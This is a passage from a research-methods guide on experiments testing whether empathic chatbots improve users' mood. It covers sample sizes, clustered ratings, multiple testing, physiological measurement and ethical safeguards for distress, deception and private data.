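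A crossed design separates the effects of the replies and the description by combining every version of one with every version of the other. Ruben and colleagues crossed the real author of a medical reply with the author they named to participants, who rated its empathy from 1 to 5:

| | Told a chatbot wrote it | Told a physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot wrote it** | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| **Physician wrote it** | 2.33 | 2.58 |

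The chatbot's replies scored higher than the physicians' by 1.07 under the physician label and 0.97 under the other label, an average of 1.02. The physician label added 0.35 to the chatbot's scores and 0.25 to the physicians', an average of 0.30. The label made little difference to the chatbot's advantage, so the effects of a reply's source and its label are roughly additive.

The estimated effect of the label is less secure than that of the real author. Ruben and colleagues excluded people who could not name the stated author or who failed other checks, which left 978 people told "physician" but only 476 told "chatbot". If the groups started out equal, the exclusions undid much of the randomisation. A new study should keep everyone in the main analysis, whatever they remember or believe about the author.

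Researchers can vary how they describe an openly artificial agent without lying. They could tell half the participants in each agent group that some versions of the program respond to feelings, which is true, and tell the other half only that it is an AI assistant. If the responsive agent improves ratings only among participants who were told about responses to feelings, expectation is probably part of the cause.

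### How many people

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two groups with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the usual approximation is:

n per group = 15.7 / d²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded from 15.68. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it, and the 2 is needed because both groups' averages are uncertain. The table assumes that mood ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Its last column also assumes that the first rating correlates at 0.6 with the second, so adjusting for the first leaves 64% of the variance.

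| True effect (d) | Points out of 100 | People per group | With adjustment for first rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 63 | 41 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 392 | 251 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1,568 | 1,004 |

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting the hypothetical 3-point benefit of responsiveness (d = 0.15) would require about 446 people per group after adjustment, or nearly 1,800 across all four groups. Planning for a much larger effect would be optimistic, because Kirk and colleagues found a difference of only 2.5 points between warm and cold agents.

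*Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, 2025) recommends analysing how much each person's score changed instead of adjusting the final score for the first. With random assignment, both methods estimate the same effect, but if the two scores correlate at 0.6, subtracting the first leaves 80% of the variance. Detecting a d of 0.2 would then take 314 people per group, compared with 251 if the final score is adjusted for the first.

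Having each person meet both agents requires fewer people. The formula becomes n = 7.84 / d², where d is now the average difference divided by the standard deviation of people's individual differences. For the 23 people in Saffaryazdi and colleagues' experiment:

d = √(7.84 / 23) ≈ 0.58

A correction for the small sample raises this to about 0.6. With the same standard deviation and correlation as before, that is roughly 11 points out of 100, about four times the difference Kirk and colleagues found. Meeting both agents also makes the study's purpose easier to guess, which is why *How does a spontaneously speaking conversational agent affect user behavior?* (2022) gave each person only one of two voices.

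Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divided 45 students among a specialised mindfulness chatbot, a general chatbot and a website. Messages became more positive with the specialised chatbot than with the general one (d = 0.99). With 15 people per group, a difference has to reach about d = 0.75 to be statistically significant, so a significant result would look large even if the true effect were d = 0.2. Ye and colleagues present their study as a pilot and call for larger samples.

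A tiny pilot can't provide the expected effect size either. Nishimura and colleagues chose a sample of 24 based on a pilot with five people. If five people show a within-person effect of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 1.5. It is safer to decide on the smallest benefit that would matter to users and choose a sample large enough to detect it.

### Counting people and counting tests

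If researchers randomly assign people to agents, the unit of analysis is the person. Twenty ratings from one user are not worth as much as one rating from each of twenty users, because some people give high ratings to everything. In the first study by Wenger and colleagues, differences between people accounted for 22% of the variation in ratings of individual replies. With 20 ratings per person, the variance of a group's average is larger than it would be if every rating were independent by a factor of:

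1 + (20 − 1) × 0.22 ≈ 5.2

The 1,200 ratings from sixty people would therefore contain only about as much information as 230 independent ratings. If each person had used one of two identical agents and the researchers treated all 1,200 ratings as independent, they would find a "significant" difference between the agents about 39% of the time instead of 5%. Averaging each person's ratings avoids this, as does a mixed model, which estimates how much each person's general level differs from the average.

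An analysis sometimes needs to account for units besides individual people. Ruben and colleagues compared average ratings of about 60 medical questions rather than the ratings of 1,454 individuals. Averaging by question shows whether the result is likely to hold for other questions, but it also makes the effect look larger because it removes much of the variation between people. In the yoked comparison, each pair shares the same emotional sentences, so the analysis should account for pairs as well as individuals.

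Testing many outcomes creates more opportunities for false positives. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Naming valence as the single main outcome solves part of the problem. But the study compares several groups, so the researchers also have to name a main comparison, here the responsive agent against the yoked one. For the other outcomes, they could use the Bonferroni correction, which is strict and divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, or the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Kirk and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method within each family of related outcomes.

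Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The method compares them in order with thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third is the last to fall below its threshold, so the first three count as significant. The Bonferroni correction would count only the first.

Preregistration means publishing these choices before collecting data. Researchers should also specify in the plan whom they will exclude, which seconds of each recording they will analyse and whether they expect arousal to rise or fall. They can still depart from the plan if they say so. Kirk and colleagues regrouped their outcomes for clarity, disclosed the change and checked that the original grouping gave the same pattern.

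The plan should specify two-sided tests so that the study can detect harm as well as benefit. The choice can also determine whether a borderline result is significant. Nishimura and colleagues used one-sided tests and reported that skin conductance was significantly higher with lively robots than with none, but their t of 1.65 with 22 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.06 one-sided and 0.11 two-sided.

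### When to measure

Recording bodily signals from 1,800 people would be expensive. The main study could run online, while a laboratory version with 100 people in each of the responsive and neutral groups could detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations in the signals. A laboratory session might look like this:

| Time | Activity | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 minutes | Sit quietly with the sensors on | Resting baseline |
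| 10–15 minutes | Type a description of a familiar route | Typing baseline |
| 15–20 minutes | Write about a current problem | First rating of valence and arousal |
| 20–30 minutes | Talk to the assigned agent | Signals around each reply |
| 30–32 minutes | Move to a separate tablet | Main rating, which the agent can't see |
| 32–37 minutes | Continue with the agent or read a magazine | Behavioural choice |
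| 1, 7 and 28 days later | Answer a short message | Mood and use of other support |

The typing baseline shows how a person's body responds to composing sentences and moving her hands. A study of a voice assistant would need a speaking baseline instead.

The program should show each reply all at once and record the exact time, so that the researchers can link a skin response to that reply. It should wait a few seconds after the user finishes typing, so that responses to the user's own words can fade. The neutral agent's replies must appear with the same delays. The researchers could then compare skin conductance in the two seconds before each reply with its peak in the eight seconds after the reply appears. They could average these changes for each person to see whether emotional replies produce larger responses than factual ones, though not whether the responses are pleasant.

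Participants should be paid the same whichever option they choose at the end, so that money doesn't influence the choice. This choice measures what people want to do, which can differ from what they rate highly, as it did for Wenger and colleagues' participants.

One conversation is unlikely to change someone's mood a month later, but a follow-up can show how quickly a benefit fades and whether anyone got worse. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial with a follow-up seven days after a single session. To study weeks of use, researchers would have to repeat the conversations on a fixed schedule. Ophir and colleagues also recommend randomly assigning the amount of use.

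### Reading the measures together

Ratings of valence and signals of arousal can combine in six ways. The table compares the responsive group with the neutral one.

| Valence rating | Bodily arousal | Possible readings | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | Falls | The agent soothed users, or it bored them and they rated it politely | Brow muscle activity and a rating of boredom |
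| Improves | Rises | The agent cheered users up, or it unsettled them and they rated it politely | Activity in the smiling and frowning muscles |
| Improves | Unchanged | Users felt more content, or only their answers changed | Facial muscle activity and a test of demand effects |
| No improvement | Falls | Users became calmer but no happier, or made less effort | A rating of arousal, and typing speed |
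| No improvement | Rises | The agent annoyed users, or it helped them face something painful | Brow muscle activity and mood the next day |
| No improvement | Unchanged | Responding had no effect, or the study missed it | The confidence interval and a check that the agents differed |

Sensors over the facial muscles can help because frowning and smiling follow valence more closely than sweating does. Nishimura and colleagues recorded the muscles that lower the brow and raise the corners of the mouth. Neither rated valence nor the activity of these muscles changed significantly with the lively robots, which suggests that viewers became more excited without enjoying the match more. Facial recordings have limits too, since people can smile out of politeness and talking moves the mouth.

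Different results don't have to mean that one measure is wrong. A user can become happier without becoming calmer, or calm down in the middle of a conversation and tense up again when it ends. Chance also produces disagreement. If an agent truly changes both valence and arousal, and the study has an independent 80% chance of detecting each, both results will be significant only 64% of the time. In 32% of studies, one will be significant and the other won't:

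2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.32

Agreement between self-reports and physiology doesn't prove that empathy caused the change either, because something else can affect both. For example, if the responsive agent's replies take longer to read, users get more rest from typing, which may make them feel better and sweat less. Agreement is more convincing when the researchers predicted it and it doesn't appear with the yoked agent, whose replies are equally long.

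A null result can be informative if the study is large enough. With 446 people per group, a measured difference of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 2 points. Researchers could rule out an average benefit of more than about 2 points, though some people might still benefit while others got worse.

### Distress, deception and private data

Asking participants about a problem they already have is easier to justify than deliberately upsetting them, and closer to how people use these agents. It can still cause distress, so participants should be able to choose the problem, skip questions and stop without losing pay. Kirk and colleagues gave people a "Report Harm" button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, and participants used it only for technical problems. *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) had an approved plan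 for responding to anyone at risk of serious distress, but flagged nobody.

The yoked agent raises a harder problem because it answers a real worry with sympathy meant for someone else. If a participant mentions suicide or abuse, every version of the agent must stop following its script and tell her where to get help, and a trained person should follow up. Excluding people in severe distress lowers the risk, but the results may then not apply to the users who most need comfort. Researchers could start with people at low risk and include more vulnerable people later, with clinical supervision.

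Some deception is hard to avoid in a yoked design. Gratch and colleagues misled speakers about who controlled the animated character, and used an actor who always named "zebra" as a favourite animal to make sure of getting the listener's role. They explained the deception afterwards. For this study, the consent form could say that some versions of the agent give replies that don't fully reflect what users write. This is honest but may make everyone more suspicious, which could weaken the effect. After the last follow-up, researchers should tell participants which version they used and let them withdraw their data, since they may feel foolish for having confided in the agent. People in the other groups could then try the responsive agent if it proved helpful.

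Physiological recordings can reveal things participants never chose to disclose. A heart recording might show an irregular rhythm, so researchers need to decide beforehand whether and how to tell the participant. When linked to a conversation, the recording also shows which topics upset the participant most, and a company could use that information to keep them talking. Researchers should store the signals separately from names and messages, delete raw data they no longer need, and share data with the agent's developer only if participants agree.

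Guingrich and Graziano waited until the end of their study to ask for permission to collect chat logs, because people who expect someone to read their messages may write differently. Waiting can work when the messages are already in the participant's own account and she can refuse to share them. It would not be acceptable for bodily signals, because researchers make those recordings themselves and need consent before they start.
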